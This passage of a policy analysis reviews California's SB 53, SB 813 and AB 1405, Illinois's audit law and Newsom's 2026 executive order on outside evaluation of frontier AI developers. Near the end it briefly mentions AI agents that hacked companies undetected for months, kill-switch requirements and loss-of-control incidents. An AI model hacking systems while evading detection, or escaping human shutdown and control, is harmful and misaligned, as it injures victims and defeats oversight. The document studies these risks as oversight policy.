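Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this objection soon after Newsom signed the law. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Later events support the warning. The Codex complaint relied on OpenAI's own statement of its model's risk rating, and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed it. A company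 that skipped a promised test and reported nothing would have been much harder to catch.

Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that SB 53 "should not" be the last word, and that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They therefore disagree with the law's critics more about how much the law is worth without these measures than about what it lacks.

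SB 53 does more than restate the voluntary system. Before 2026, a large developer could ignore its safety plan, drop it or lie about it with little legal risk, and now each of those can bring a fine. But it also writes self-assessment into law, because developers still choose the tests, set the standard for passing them and decide how far to involve outsiders. This is a serious flaw even if the law is treated only as a way to gather evidence, since the companies select most of the evidence that lawmakers will use to decide whether to trust them.

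The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope, but notes that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether it keeps the definition of "frontier" current. When OpenAI proposed stricter monitoring in August 2026, a critic told Fortune that the cost of extra staff, technology and review committees would fall hardest on young companies and create a "moat" around established ones. This is a reasonable concern about duties that apply to every developer, but a poor argument against outside checks on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford them.

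## Does California now require outside evaluation?

No bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in California by July 1, 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In September Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit and evaluate AI, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire any of them.

### The earlier attempts

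The audit clause dropped from SB 53 was one of several that legislators have proposed since 2025. The table shows where each bill stood when the committee wrote its analysis.

| Bill | Who would have needed an auditor | Position on July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Signed in 2025 without the audits |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Signed in 2025 without the audits |
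| SB 503 | Developers of health care AI | Before the Assembly without the audits |
| AB 1064 | Developers of companion chatbots for children | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| AB 1018 | Developers of software for "consequential decisions" | Before the Senate with the audits |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Before the Legislature with the audits |

Legislators removed the audit requirements from SB 53, SB 243 and SB 503 but kept other duties. SB 243 still requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. The removal of audits was therefore not limited to frontier models, and SB 53 may have lost its clause partly because of a general reluctance to require audits of AI.

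The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposing AB 1405, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors. The groups argued that whether an auditor comes from outside the company matters less than whether the auditor belongs to a real profession, with credentials, clear standards, a duty of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a field and lacked both standard procedures and the resources for such complex work.

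The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the missing framework rather than a lack of interest in audits. That is a generous reading of the trade groups' letter, since the bill it opposed would have started to build such a framework. But their objection had merit, because a company that must show an outsider its trade secrets and accept the outsider's published opinion has good reason to ask who the outsider is and what happens if the work is bad. This supports creating an auditing profession before requiring companies to use it, which is roughly what California did next.

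### SB 813 and the evaluators

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Both give the work to the Government Operations Agency, which would also have written the rules for auditors under SB 1047.

Under SB 813, the agency will designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no date for the first designation.

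Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the state judges the evaluator but does not set a test that a model must pass. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free of the assessed company's control. An evaluator may charge the company market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Such an evaluator is a second party under the working group's definition, because it has a commercial tie to the developer. Senator Jerry McNerney's office nevertheless calls the assessments "independent, third-party".

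The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should bring in people who understand the models, but it gives companies a say in the criteria for their own evaluators.

Designated organizations must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and any changes in funding that affect their independence. They do not have to report what they found in any company's model, so a legislator could learn how an evaluator tests for biological risks without learning whether any model had failed.

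SB 813 no longer includes the protection from lawsuits that was in its 2025 version. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done under the law's standards, but the audit is not conclusive.

### AB 1405 and the auditors

AB 1405 regulates people who conduct a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the definition of this term as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a company had followed its SB 53 framework would count, but a laboratory experiment on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably would not.

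According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required, so it would have had little to regulate until the Legislature passed an audit requirement. The enacted definition also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily.

The agency must open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures and the standards it applies. The law includes no examination, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, so the registry will identify auditors without showing companies how good they are.

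The rules for conducting audits are stricter than the rules for registering as an auditor. A registered auditor must not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it can accept ordinary payment for the audit. It cannot audit a system it helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the past year. Its team must have the expertise the audit needs. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy most of these requirements.

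Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating for one as soon as they finish.

The auditor's report must describe the results and the evidence for them, ways to fix each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope. It must also disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access to information or systems. The working group wanted the public to have this kind of detail about outside tests, but legislators cut it from SB 53. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it or send it to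 the state.

Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also prohibits auditing firms from punishing employees who report violations. These provisions meet some of the trade groups' demands, especially those for independence and accountability. The law only partly meets the demand for clear standards, because an auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

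### Must any developer hire an auditor?

News coverage of the signing was confusing about whether outside evaluation is required. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to California's "new audit requirements", but the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* called SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

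McNerney's office described SB 813 accurately. Under one section of the bill, no one has to engage a verification organization or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. AB 1405 imposes requirements on auditors, but not on the companies that might hire them.

A large developer releasing a new model in March 2029 could refuse all outside evaluation without violating either law. SB 53 would only require it to summarize the extent of any outside involvement. If it hired a firm to check whether it had followed its safety framework, the firm would have to be registered and independent, but the developer could keep an unfavorable report to itself. If it hired biologists to test whether the model gave dangerous advice, they would probably not need to register.

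The companion chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have required annual audits by people who met the attorney general's standards. The audits would have checked compliance with companion chatbot rules and would not have been a general check on the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

McNerney also said that SB 813 "codifies one of the primary recommendations of the governor's blue-ribbon panel on AI", meaning the working group. The law serves the group's aim of more third-party assessment, but the group did not recommend that the state designate evaluators, and SB 813 leaves out the safe harbor for researchers that the group proposed.

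### Who supported the laws?

The July version of SB 813 was more ambitious. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of AI standards. Auditors would have used the minimum standards to check compliance with state law, and verification organizations would have used the advanced standards to identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum.

The nonprofit Fathom still sponsored the bill. Other supporters included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization; Oakland Privacy; and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that wanted a central council on AI. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that a standing commission could update technical requirements that would soon become obsolete in a statute. Encode and Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, said they would support the bill if McNerney amended it. Encode wanted the Legislature to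 appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to let it appoint two.

TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that California's definition of exceptional safety might conflict with the definitions that Ohio and Connecticut were developing. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless amended because it doubted that seven people could have enough expertise to judge AI in fields as different as medicine, transport and cybersecurity. It said established standards organizations could draw on thousands of specialists.

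The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later amendments removed the commission and its standards and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The July text also drops the explicit statement that no company has to hire an evaluator. These changes addressed the trade groups' main objections, but the same groups had complained about a lack of standards, and the amendments removed the body that would have written them. The Chamber could reply that bad standards are worse than none, and that standards organizations are better placed to write them.

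The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the changes the same day by 37 to 0. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 31 to 7. A bill that required nothing of developers was easier to vote for, so these margins are weak evidence of how many legislators would support compulsory audits.

The Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI also supported AB 1405, as did BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. BABL AI's chief executive testified for the bill in 2025. He said it could strengthen trust in AI audits, which is plausible, but his company stands to benefit if the state makes its profession look more respectable.

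### Illinois and the claim that audits were impracticable

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which copies much of SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold, but adds annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over compliance. The report must list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed, and a lead auditor must sign it.

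This closely resembles SB 1047's audits, except that the public will see only a high-level summary instead of a redacted report. Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full report.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Government Operations Agency | AI auditors | Large frontier developers |
| What outsiders examine | Risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Illinois law |
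| Must a developer hire them? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who receives the results | Not specified | The company | The company and state officials, with a public summary |
| Deadline in the law | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 | Audits from 2028 |

Illinois's 2026 audit requirement weakens the claim that lawmakers could not require audits until an AI auditing profession existed. The Legislature passed it with the support of two companies that the audits will cover. It told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", borrowing from existing professions instead of waiting for AI-specific standards.

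Outside auditors are better equipped to check compliance than to test models. An experienced auditor already knows how to compare records with a written promise, interview staff and check who can overrule whom. Judging whether a test would reveal a model's ability to help with a cyberattack requires much rarer skills. The immaturity of evaluation science was therefore a weaker argument against the audits in SB 1047 and SB 53 than against a law requiring outsiders to test models.

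But Illinois has not yet shown that such audits are useful. Nobody has completed one under the law, and companies may struggle to find enough competent auditors by 2028. The list of required contents also does not include the auditor's judgment of whether a developer's framework is strict enough.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is intended to fix that weakness. It would make large developers hire a federally licensed verification organization every six months. The organization would check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework and risk monitoring were adequate, and it would have access to staff and unredacted documents.

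The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a similar shift at Anthropic. In 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually but was unsure what form would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic proposed that evaluators be largely free to publish their concerns, and that government grants or pooled funds help them stay financially independent of the companies they assess. An established company can afford such rules more easily than a new competitor can, but Anthropic's change of position still makes it harder to argue that the whole industry considers them unworkable.

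### The September executive order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to work faster. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for SB 813's criteria up eight months, to May 1, 2027, and the deadline for AB 1405's registry up 13 months, to December 1, 2027. The date when registration becomes compulsory stays the same, so unregistered auditors can keep working until the end of 2028.

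The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. It had to consider at least four ideas:

- requiring large frontier developers to let designated verification organizations work inside their offices and conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce;
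- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- extending incident reports to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The order does not require anyone to test a model before release. Evaluators who worked inside a company could examine a model early, but the order only raises the question of whether such a requirement would be feasible and effective. It also does not create rights that anyone could enforce in court against the state.

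Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, wrote that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The kill switch resembles SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and outside checks on safety frameworks resemble its audits. Newsom justified the urgency by citing apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These incidents were some of the evidence he had found missing from SB 1047.

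Newsom named four advisers on September 23 in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. They had less than eight weeks, while the 2025 working group took almost nine months.

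### The November recommendations

The agency's recommendations go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed that the state, instead of companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, including before release.

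The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

These proposals are stronger on testing than the bill Newsom vetoed, which left the safety protocols and tests to developers. The November plan would also apply baseline standards to all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's earlier complaint about smaller models. When he announced the plan, he accused President Trump of letting the fox guard the henhouse by leaving regulation to the companies, a criticism that applies fairly well to much of SB 53.

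The plan is hard to carry out because it requires testing every AI company's models at each stage. Evaluators were already scarce when California was considering annual audits of a handful of companies, and this plan would need many more. California has not yet published the criteria for designating verification organizations and may not do so until May 2027. A law passed early in 2027 would have to delay the testing requirement, start with the largest developers, or accept evaluators the state had not approved.

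The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature turns them into law. Any such bill would go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
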